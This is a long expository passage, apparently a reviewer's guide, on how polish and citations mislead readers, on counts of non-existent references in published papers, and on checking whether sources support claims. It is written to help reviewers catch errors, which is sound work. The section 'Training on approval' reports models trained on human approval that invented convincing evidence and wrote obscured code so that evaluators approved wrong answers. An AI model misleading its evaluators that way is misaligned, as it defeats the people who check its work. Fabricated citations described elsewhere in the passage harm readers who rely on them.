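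Length also affects readers in controlled experiments. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to use a model's explanation to estimate the chance that its answer was right. In the experiments that varied the explanations, with 179 participants, longer ones made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Wording that reflected the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to the truth. Such wording would help reviewers too, but an author who wants a proposal approved has little reason to ask for it.

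People can remain overconfident even when they have help checking a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims using retrieved passages, AI explanations or both. Their average confidence was above 60% even when they were wrong, and spending longer on the task barely improved accuracy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that most people get wrong. Participants who saw only an AI answer agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones, and spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers attributed this to choosing hard questions, but it still illustrates how people may spend less time examining a plausible error than a surprising truth.

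Researchers seem harder to impress with citations. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where researchers compare pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. The number of citations was not a dominant factor in their votes, and they preferred citations that were relevant and supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers, allowing for differences in length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while drawing on a wider spread of sources made it 1.8 points more likely. Length had no significant effect. A smaller set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators gave results in the same direction, and these annotators also marked down answers whose citations did not match their reference lists.

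*OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite for AI-written literature reviews. Evaluators consistently preferred responses with more citations, and a large difference in citation count almost settled the choice. The task may explain much of the difference in results, because a literature review is partly meant to cover the field, and one with five references may be a bad review.

None of this shows that researchers would notice a false reference. The annotators had access to the sources, but we can't tell from their votes whether they opened them. Readers can see from the page alone that a citation has no entry in the reference list, but they would have to look up a tidy entry to find out that the work doesn't exist. In SciArena, both answers in a pair also drew on the same retrieved papers, so voters would have had few non-existent references to catch.

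### Training on approval

Readers' approval also affects how models write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that get high predicted ratings. If raters approve of answers with convincing errors, the training may produce more of those errors.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now several generations old. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 3,700 words and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether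 a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

After the models were trained, evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more accurate. Evaluators approved a much larger share of the wrong answers.

| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
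| Questions, scored by a model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, scored by two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the problem. The trained version argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. It also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. As in the Atlassian experiment, people approved more bad work even though it was no easier to read.

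*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) is the main follow-up, and it weakens the claim about training. The researchers examined the original study's code and found that it had cut the stories very short during training. In about 87% of cases, what remained was too little to answer the question. The model that scored the answers never saw the stories, so training could reward answers only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the two question-answering settings with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the original effect disappeared. They did not rerun the other settings or the tests on people, and they still think that optimizing for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

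The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about what normal training does to models, but it is better evidence about readers, because the evaluators did approve those wrong answers, whatever flaw in the training had produced them. The evaluators were also very short of time, since most people need about 15 minutes to read 3,700 words. A reviewer with a free afternoon should do better, but might not with fifteen new drafts to review.

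### Experts and lay readers

Most of the people in the experiments on polish, citations and length were office workers, paid online participants or chatbot users. Reviewers are supposed to know the subject, and some evidence suggests that expertise protects them. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) added irrelevant brain science to explanations of psychological findings. Lay readers and neuroscience students found bad explanations more satisfying when they included the brain science, but experts did not. In *The Nonsense Math Effect*, Eriksson (2012) added a meaningless equation to research abstracts and showed them to 200 people with postgraduate degrees. Participants tended to rate the research higher with the equation, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

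Atlassian's results suggest something similar. Managers and people over 45 caught the flaws about as often in either version, but entry-level staff and people under 30 caught them much less often in the polished one. The company doesn't say how many people were in each group, and managers aren't necessarily experts on help desks.

Reviewers who are hard to impress can still miss errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers were experts, and they missed at least two-thirds of the planted errors. That finding is well established, but the claim that AI polish makes expert reviewers miss more is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments gave working reviewers a rough and a polished version of the same paper with the same errors. The effect probably exists but is smaller for reviewers who stay within their own field.

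Many technical documents cover more fields than one reviewer knows. A proposal for digital credentials may involve cryptography, data formats and privacy law, and a cryptographer who reviews it is a lay reader for much of the rest. Eriksson's participants were also experienced readers of research, yet the equation impressed those trained in less mathematical fields.

Expertise helps least with references. Language models are most accurate about famous papers, so an expert who recognizes ten of the sample document's 60 references will probably find all ten correct. That is reassuring, but the invented references are more likely to be among the other 50.

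## References to works that do not exist

Some incorrect references cite works that do exist. If the error is a typo, such as "Smtih" for "Smith", a reader can still tell which work the author meant. A corrupted record of a real work can take longer to trace. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 conference paper that cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". Neither Google Scholar nor the computing index DBLP listed that title, but a longer search found a paper with a much longer title by the same two people at the same conference.

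Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper that cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a paper from a 2021 conference. They checked the conference's complete proceedings and it wasn't there. The security paper came out before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't be the only source of references to works that don't exist.

An identifier that leads to a different work does not show whether the cited work exists. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the study with the orthodontics identifier was real. But *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an invented paper, "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", whose identifier opens a real paper with a different title and authors.

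Some references are hard to classify as either invented or garbled versions of real ones. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in the journal *Nature*, gives an example involving Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers. A paper in a dental journal cited a work attributed to him that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors said a language model had suggested the reference, and the journal corrected it. Cabanac could tell which work the model had garbled, but someone who searched only for the exact title might have counted the reference as invented.

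### Why invented references look real

GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference. Its staff confirmed 100 references in 53 of the papers as probable hallucinations. Three to five reviewers had assessed each of these 53 papers. Ansari sorted the 100 references into five types and assigned each a main fault and a secondary one.

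| Type | What is wrong | Main fault | Second fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Authors, title, venue and identifiers are all invented | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real details are mixed with false ones | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier leads to an unrelated paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | The model left a blank unfilled | 2 | 4 |
| Semantic hallucination | The title suits the field but belongs to no work | 1 | 63 |

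Not all of the cited works are non-existent. One of the 27 cases of partial corruption cites a real paper on reasoning, but omits two authors, adds one and gives the wrong conference. Ansari also classified the references without a second person to confirm the labels. Ansari stresses that all 100 references combine two faults, but this follows from the method, which assigned two to each. The pairings are more informative, since 50 of the 66 total fabrications had a plausible title as their second fault.

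Ansari argues that the common faults get past the quick checks a busy reviewer might make. An invented reference can have a title that sounds right for the field, a link that works and familiar author names. Naddaf and Quill examine one invented reference, to a supposed article on single-session interventions for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The first author has published on such interventions, and the co-authors have published with the first author. The volume number is plausible for 2022, and the page range is plausible for the volume. The DOI begins like others from that journal but leads nowhere.

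Agreement among a reference's details used to be good evidence that the work existed, because inventing consistent details took more work than copying a real record, but a language model can invent them with no extra work. Suppose a reviewer glances at the names, the title and the journal, and each check alone would miss half of all invented references. If the checks were independent, one in eight invented references would pass all three. If the same references tend to pass every check, as many as half could pass all three, and the reviewer would learn very little from the second and third checks. To learn more, the reviewer has to open a single record and confirm that every detail matches it.

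Plausibility can't fully explain why reviewers miss these references, though. One reference in an accepted paper named its author as "Firstname Lastname" and ended with a note that the address still needed updating. Any reviewer who read that line would probably have queried it, so it seems that no reviewer read it.

### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many non-existent references have entered the scientific literature. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. They took the papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

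The researchers extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large bibliographic databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They found a sufficiently similar title for 95.1% of the references. Many of the others cited something other than an academic work, or had titles that the software had misread. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to remove the non-academic items, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second search with cleaned-up titles reduced that to 1.54%. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

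Some of the references still unmatched at the end were real but had formatting problems or cited works that the databases did not cover. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as the ordinary error rate and counted only the rise above it, rather than judging each reference individually. If 1% of references had gone unmatched before language models and 1.4% did afterwards, the estimate would be 0.4%, but nobody could tell which references those were.

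The table gives the excess for August 2025. The last two columns show how much the share of papers with unmatched references grew over the period, in percentage points.

| Repository | Excess share of references | Estimated number that month | Growth in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Growth in papers with at least 50% unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
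| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

The monthly numbers add up to about 12,700. Nearly two-thirds are in PubMed Central, which has a low rate but a very large number of papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 non-existent references entered the four repositories in 2025, assuming the trends continued until December.

Zhao and colleagues consider this a lower bound, partly because their matching was lenient about spelling and formatting. The Google Scholar step may also have let through invented works that several papers had already cited. But the excess probably includes some real papers whose titles a model reworded, since those references would not match either. The evidence that language models caused most of the rise is circumstantial but fairly strong. Both arXiv subfields and individual papers had more of these references when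 their abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (the correlation across subfields was 0.44). The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began getting large numbers of references from models only when the models gained search tools.

As the last two columns show, the false references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, papers with a few unmatched references became much more common, while papers whose references were mostly unmatched remained rare. SSRN is a partial exception. The NeurIPS cases fit the arXiv pattern, with one or two bad references in 49 of the 53 papers. A reviewer who spot-checks five references in such a paper will probably find no bad ones. The sample document, in which 3 of 60 references do not exist, is a bad case because its 5% rate is about 13 times the estimated excess on arXiv.

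The authors listed in the invented references were less likely than those in real references to match any existing researcher. But when they did match, the researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those listed in comparable real references. So a reviewer reassured by a well-known name may be relying on a detail that models are especially likely to supply.

### What moderators and journals let through

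Moderators at arXiv screen manuscripts before posting them, but they do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025 the rate of non-existent references in rejected manuscripts was 2.2%, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, probably because careless papers also have other faults. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references were in manuscripts it accepted.

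The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there, even though journals have more time and more reviewers. Rates of non-existent references were markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth, but there was no consistent trend in between, so readers could not rely on a journal's standing.

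The 85.3% may understate how well publishers do, because it covers only preprints that a journal went on to publish. Joe Shockman, chief executive of Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, told Naddaf and Quill that the software flags about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published work. Naddaf and Quill infer that publishers catch a large proportion of them. Both findings could be right if journals reject the worst submissions but seldom correct individual references in the papers they accept.

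### Why other counts differ

Topaz and colleagues reported much lower figures in a letter to *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they audited nearly 2.5 million papers and found 4,406 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate was one in 458, and for papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

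Computing conferences have higher rates. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology. They found 20 papers with such references in 2024 and 275 in 2025, including 154 at the last of that year's conferences, where the rate reached 3.70%. Xu and colleagues searched 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Software flagged 2,530 references, and sixteen assistants checked them by hand, each reference at least twice. They could not trace 603 references, which appeared in 486 papers. Another 136 were corrupted records.

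For *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to check references in a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers. Software ranked the publications by how suspicious they looked, and *Nature*'s staff checked the top 100. In 65 of these, at least one reference seemed to be to a work that does not exist. If 65 in the whole sample is typical of the 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 of them contain such a reference.

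| Count | Publications from 2025 | Share affected | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, reported by Retraction Watch | Biomedical papers | 0.22% | References that an AI-assisted audit judged fabricated |
| GPTZero's cases, analysed by Ansari | NeurIPS papers | 1.1% | Probable hallucinations confirmed by staff |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security papers | 1.61% | Untraceable works and corrupted records |
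| Naddaf and Quill | Publications in all subjects | about 1.6% | Untraceable works in the 100 most suspicious publications |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language-technology papers | 2.59% | No matching work, or at least two key details wrong |

Part of the spread comes from differences between subjects. Zhao and colleagues also found higher rates in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields, and researchers in computing took up language models early. Counting rules also affect the rates. Sakai and colleagues included references that resembled a real paper but had two details, such as the authors and the venue, that matched no reliable source. Under a stricter definition, some of those would be corrupted records. But they looked only at references that mentioned their own field's conferences or arXiv, so they must have missed others. *Nature*'s figure is also likely to be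 low, because nobody checked a few hundred other publications that the software flagged as risky.

Xu and colleagues found that from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers each year had an untraceable or corrupted reference, with no clear jump after ChatGPT's release. If the average for those years, 0.89%, is taken as the baseline, more than half of the 1.61% in 2025 could be the ordinary error rate. The remaining 0.72 percentage points come to roughly 105 of 14,607 papers.

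The estimates differ most between two studies of much the same literature. Topaz and colleagues' total works out at one fabricated reference in about 22,000, while Zhao and colleagues' excess for PubMed Central in August 2025 is one in 370. The first figure is an average that includes earlier years, when fabrication was rarer, but the difference would still be more than tenfold after correcting for that. Topaz and colleagues had to identify each fabricated reference individually, and used AI to set aside references with only formatting discrepancies, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted all unmatched titles in excess of the earlier rate. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article said that Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* letter had also excluded references without a working identifier, where the crudest inventions are likely to be. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane said that the letter gave too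 few details of its method to judge. The true rate for biomedicine is probably somewhere between the two, but these studies aren't enough to determine where.

All these counts cover work that had passed some screening. Rates among submissions can be far higher. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal of political economy, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

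### What authors and reviewers say they check

Xu and colleagues surveyed computing researchers on how they handle references and got 94 usable replies. Of the respondents, 39 (41.5%) admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 31 said they came across hallucinated references often or very often.

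Only 30 respondents answered as reviewers, of whom 23 did not thoroughly check references and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Even if these 30 were a random sample of reviewers, the true share who do not check thoroughly could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. But the researchers recruited through social media and emails to 300 people, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject. People also tend to overstate their diligence. In the same survey, 86.7% claimed to verify references, which is hard to reconcile with the 41.5% who copied entries unchecked.

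The replies suggest why so few false references are caught. Of the respondents, 91.5% thought authors were mainly responsible for references, and only 3.2% named reviewers. Reviewers who believe checking is the author's job will skip it, and many authors skip it too.

### How often models invent references

Xu and colleagues also asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computing. About half of the 331,809 references they obtained were invalid. The invalid share ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. It was 28% for references dated 2000 and nearly 99% for those dated 2025. Reviewers therefore have most reason to suspect recent works, which databases are also least likely to have indexed yet.

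These rates are not a guide to ordinary use. The researchers asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, which pushes a model to keep producing references after it has run out of real ones. Nearly all the models they tested date from 2025 and are now several generations old. But Topaz and colleagues still found made-up references when they tested models from 2026 without web search.

Research agents, which search for sources before they write, should cite fewer nonexistent works, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning on web search, but they used another company's service and may not have activated the models' full search tools. Zhao and colleagues found no levelling off of nonexistent references in published papers up to August 2025, when search tools were already common. Authors may not have been using these tools, or the tools may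 not have worked well enough.

An agent can also copy a false reference from a database. Sakai and colleagues found a non-existent conference paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", listed in Google Scholar because other papers had cited it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Corrupted records can be copied too. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in 16 papers, probably because OpenReview's "cite" button supplied it. A Google Scholar entry based only on citations therefore does not show that a work exists. The reviewer has to find the work itself, or at least the publisher's page for it.

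### Tracing one reference

A reviewer can practice checking references on the AI-written essay posted to the W3C group. The essay attributes its figures on non-existent software packages, 5.2% and 21.7%, to "Vu et al., 2024".

The reviewer would start with the essay's source list. The eighth entry lists "Hallucinated Package Names in LLM Code Generation" by D. Vu and others, 2024. It includes a few words on the subject but no journal, conference, identifier or web address. Several other entries have addresses or identifiers, so their absence here is a small warning.

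The next step is to search for the title. Searches of the web and arXiv turn up no such work. A careful reviewer would also try DBLP, Google Scholar and Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, before saying for certain that the paper does not exist. But a 2024 paper on a much-discussed subject should be easy to find, so this one very probably does not exist.

A reviewer could get from the entry to the real paper only by searching for the two percentages. That search leads to *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), which tested 16 models on 576,000 samples of code. Its abstract gives both figures, the first as "at least 5.2%", but none of its six authors is called Vu.

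The false name is plausible. Duc-Ly Vu is the first author of *Typosquatting and Combosquatting Attacks on the Python Ecosystem*, which deals with malicious packages whose names resemble genuine ones. The model may have combined Vu's name with the findings of Spracklen and colleagues, but this is a guess. Knowing Vu's work might well have led a reviewer to accept the reference.

A reviewer who finds the real paper also learns how old the figures are. They describe models from 2024 or earlier, and *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* has since repeated the test on models from 2026.

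Even a reference to a real paper may contain errors. The conference's page for the paper by Spracklen and colleagues provides a ready-made citation that omits the sixth author, Murtuza Jadliwala. Anyone who copies it will publish an incomplete author list, but readers will still find the paper quickly because the title is correct.

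## Claims, and whether their sources support them

The W3C essay's figures on non-existent packages come from the paper by Spracklen and colleagues, not from "Vu et al.". A reviewer who has found the right paper still has to check whether it supports what the essay claims.

The reviewer first isolates each claim. The essay's sentence contains two, one about commercial models (5.2%) and one about open-weight models (21.7%). *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-written answers on Reddit, split every answer into single claims because one verdict on a whole sentence would not show which part lacked support. The reviewer also has to decide which claims a citation covers, since a reference at the end of a paragraph may apply to the last sentence or to the whole paragraph.

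The reviewer then gets the source, preferably the full text, since an abstract leaves out most of the conditions on a finding. Finding the relevant passage is easy if the claim contains an unusual number to search for. Otherwise it can be slow, because the source may use different words or spread the evidence over several pages.

With the passage open, the reviewer compares its numbers, scope and strength with the essay's. Both of the essay's numbers match the abstract, but the essay applies the results to commercial and open-weight models in general, while the paper covers only models from 2024 or earlier. The essay also drops the abstract's "at least" before the first figure. The reviewer then concludes that the paper partly supports the sentence, which the author could fix by adding "at least" and the age of the models.

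Researchers who do many of these checks use more than two verdicts. The legal researchers' system in *GANDR* (2026) sorts claims into supported, partly supported, unsupported and miscited. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) also distinguishes a source that contradicts the claim from one that never mentions it. The table uses verdicts from both papers to judge an invented claim, that a new format makes messages 30% smaller.

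| What the reviewer finds in the cited source | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Messages of the relevant kind shrank by 30% on average | Supported |
| Long messages shrank by 30%, and nobody tested short ones | Partly supported |
| Messages shrank by 13% | Contradicted |
| Nothing about message size | Unsupported |
| Nothing about message size, but another paper reports the 30% | Miscited |
| A payment page | Not checked |

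### Hard cases

A source often supports a weaker claim than the one in the document. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, collected examples from AI research reports. Some reports left out the conditions on a finding. One stated that models built on self-attention need substantially fewer parameters than their rivals, although its sources showed only that some of these models needed less computing power in particular comparisons. Another cited sources describing three techniques that can each make a model cheaper to run, and concluded that using all three "ensures" that a huge model stays fast, though nobody had tested them together. Others used wording that was too strong, such as "fundamentally resolves" for a method that only reduces a problem.

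Comparing numbers will not expose claims like these. *ScientistCrew* (2026) tested AI auditors by planting similar errors in a paper and leaving every number unchanged. One error extended a result from one dataset to two. Another presented a mechanism as confirmed although the paper contained no measurement of it.

A source may also only repeat another source, which medical researchers call a secondary quotation. For example, the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) credits Xu and others with finding that about 11% of 98,020 claims had insufficient support. An author who cites the survey for that figure has copied it correctly, but the survey's sentence does not name the systems that produced the claims, so a reviewer would have to check the original for them. Repetition can also make a claim look better supported than it is, since five pages that agree may all depend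 on one. This may be getting more common on the web. *RAG Collapse* (2026) estimates that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited in June 2026 were AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. Such estimates can be wrong about individual pages, but a page that a model compiled from other pages is at best a secondary source.

Sometimes a claim is right but its source is wrong. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that put the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct, and the model named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. A reviewer should report this as a wrong reference, not a false claim, or the author may delete a true sentence.

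Reviewers cannot open some cited sources. In *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search products, software could not read about 15% of the cited pages because they were behind a paywall or no longer available. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that the researchers' software was blocked from between 6.6% and 17.0% of the URLs that models cited, mostly at academic publishers. Nearly all of those pages existed, so a person with a library subscription could probably have read many of them.

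An abstract is free to read and may settle a claim about a study's main result, but it cannot show what the study left out. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a claim that earlier researchers had never tested one component of their methods separately. The abstracts of four related papers mentioned no such test, but the full papers might have included one, so both the human and the automated assessment left the claim as unverifiable. A reviewer in this position can ask the author to quote the relevant passage, which is easy for an author who has read the source.

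### How often people misreport their sources

People were misreporting their sources long before chatbots, so AI-assisted text should be compared with text people write on their own. The best comparison comes from medicine, where researchers have been checking each other's citations since the 1980s. They use "quotation" for any statement an author attributes to a source, whether or not it is word for word.

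*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong. The seriously wrong ones made up 11.9% of all quotations. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. It estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% were seriously wrong.

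Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in accuracy over almost 40 years. Many of the older studies had overstated the error rate by dividing the number of errors by the number of references, although a paper cites each reference about 1.56 times on average. Ten errors in a paper with 40 references would give a rate of 25%, but those references would support about 62 quotations, so the rate per quotation is 16%. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the original 28 studies per quotation, the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. Mogull (2017) made a similar correction in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* and arrived at 14.5%.

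In these studies, a serious error means that the source does not support the claim at all. One author wrote that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error does not undermine the main point. For example, one author wrote "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count secondary quotations as errors, and these made up 5.3% of quotations.

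Rates vary widely around the average, and a new study could plausibly find one anywhere from 5% to 46%. Part of this variation comes from differences in judgement. Researchers measure agreement between two assessors with kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.73 in the studies that reported it, but was only 0.26 for minor errors in the one study that looked at them separately.

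Nobody has done the same for standards proposals, so the medical rates are only a rough guide to the sample document. If each of its 60 sourced claims cites a different reference, 57 cite a real work. At the medical rates, about ten of those 57 would misreport the work they cite, four or five of them seriously, even if no AI had been involved.

### How often AI research reports do

Several groups have run support checks on AI research agents. *DeepTRACE* tested nine search products with 303 questions in August 2025, using a language model to compare each statement with the pages it cited. In GPT-5's deep research mode, 79.1% of citations supported the statement, compared with 72.3% for YouChat, 62.1% for Copilot and 58.0% for Perplexity. For Gemini, the paper gives 50.3% in its results table but 40.3% in its text.

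Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models, including 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The links those 11 provided worked at least 94% of the time and led to a relevant page at least 80% of the time. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, so a reviewer who opens a link and finds a relevant page has learned little about whether it supports the claim. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

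Jeong found a lower error rate among biomedical agents. Of 4,863 citations, only 0.7% did not lead to a paper. A language model classified 15.9% of the rest as leading to a paper that did not support the claim, and a model from a different family classified 10.6% that way.

Singha Roy and colleagues checked only each report's main conclusions, asking whether all its cited sources together justified them. A language model scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The table counts conclusions that scored 3 or more, meaning they were materially stronger than the evidence.

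| Study | What the researchers checked | Share that failed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Quotations in medical texts | 16.9% (8.0% seriously) | People |
| *DeepTRACE* | Citations from five deep research products | 21% to 50% | Language model |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited claims from 11 leading models | 23% to 61% | Language model |
| Jeong | Biomedical citations that led to a real paper | 10.6% or 15.9% | Two language models |
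| Singha Roy and colleagues | Main conclusions from seven systems | 23% to 93% | Language model |

The figures in the table depend on how each study judged claims, so they don't establish that AI is up to five times as bad as a doctor. Onweller and colleagues failed a claim even if the judge was only uncertain, and they applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. In *DeepTRACE*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and those of human annotators was only 0.62. When Singha Roy and colleagues had a person score some of the conclusions the judge had scored, that person agreed with 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

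Jeong's figures are probably the fairest comparison, since they also come from medicine and a wrong paper is much the same as a serious quotation error. They are somewhat higher than the human 8.0%, though Jeong's agents were attempting unsolved research questions. According to Singha Roy and colleagues, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared overstatement directly, examining about 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts and finding them nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralize. The models in that study are now old, but AI research reports probably do misreport their sources more often than medical authors do, slightly more often for the best systems and much more often for the worst.

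One reason is that agents seldom read what they cite. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna typically showed fewer than 600 characters of a page. The researchers then gave both models the full documents and told them to match each claim to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less. An author who uses such an agent could provide both before asking anyone for a review.

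An unsupported statement in an AI report may come from a real source that the report cites incompletely or not at all. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through AI-Q, an Nvidia system in which several agents search and take notes, and another assembles the report. That last agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of its errors were inventions. In the rest, the information was in the notes it received, but the citation was missing or incomplete. A reviewer who finds an unsupported claim therefore has some reason to ask the author for a better source before calling it false.

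### Claims without a source

The other 60 claims in the sample document have no citation. Some report the author's own results, some follow from a derivation, and some compare the proposal with existing work. A reviewer can't investigate them all, but most don't matter much.

To find the claims that matter to a document's recommendation, a reviewer can ask of each one whether the recommendation would survive if the claim were false. If a document recommends a new format because it makes messages 30% smaller without slowing devices down, a false size claim would defeat the case for the format, but a wrong year for the invention of an older format would not affect it. Singha Roy and colleagues had a model pick out the claims that state a report's positions or takeaways, and it found about seven per report. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, likewise send a claim for outside verification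 only if it could affect their judgement of a report. They include premises, and a reviewer should too, because the 30% figure may depend on a remark on page 6 that the test messages came from real traffic.

A reviewer can check some of these claims with only a calculator. For example, a document might include the claim that random 64-bit identifiers make it practically impossible for any two of a billion messages to share one. A billion messages form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and each pair has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching, where 2⁶⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Dividing the number of pairs by 2⁶⁴ gives about a 2.7% chance of a collision. That is too high to call practically impossible, and a designer who needs a lower risk will have to use longer identifiers.

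Reported results can also contradict each other. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, describe two tests that predate language models. The program statcheck recalculates p-values, which researchers use to judge statistical significance, from the other statistics in the paper. Its developers ran it on roughly 250,000 p-values and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers that reported them. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the total must be a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so a paper that reports 3.48 contains a mistake.

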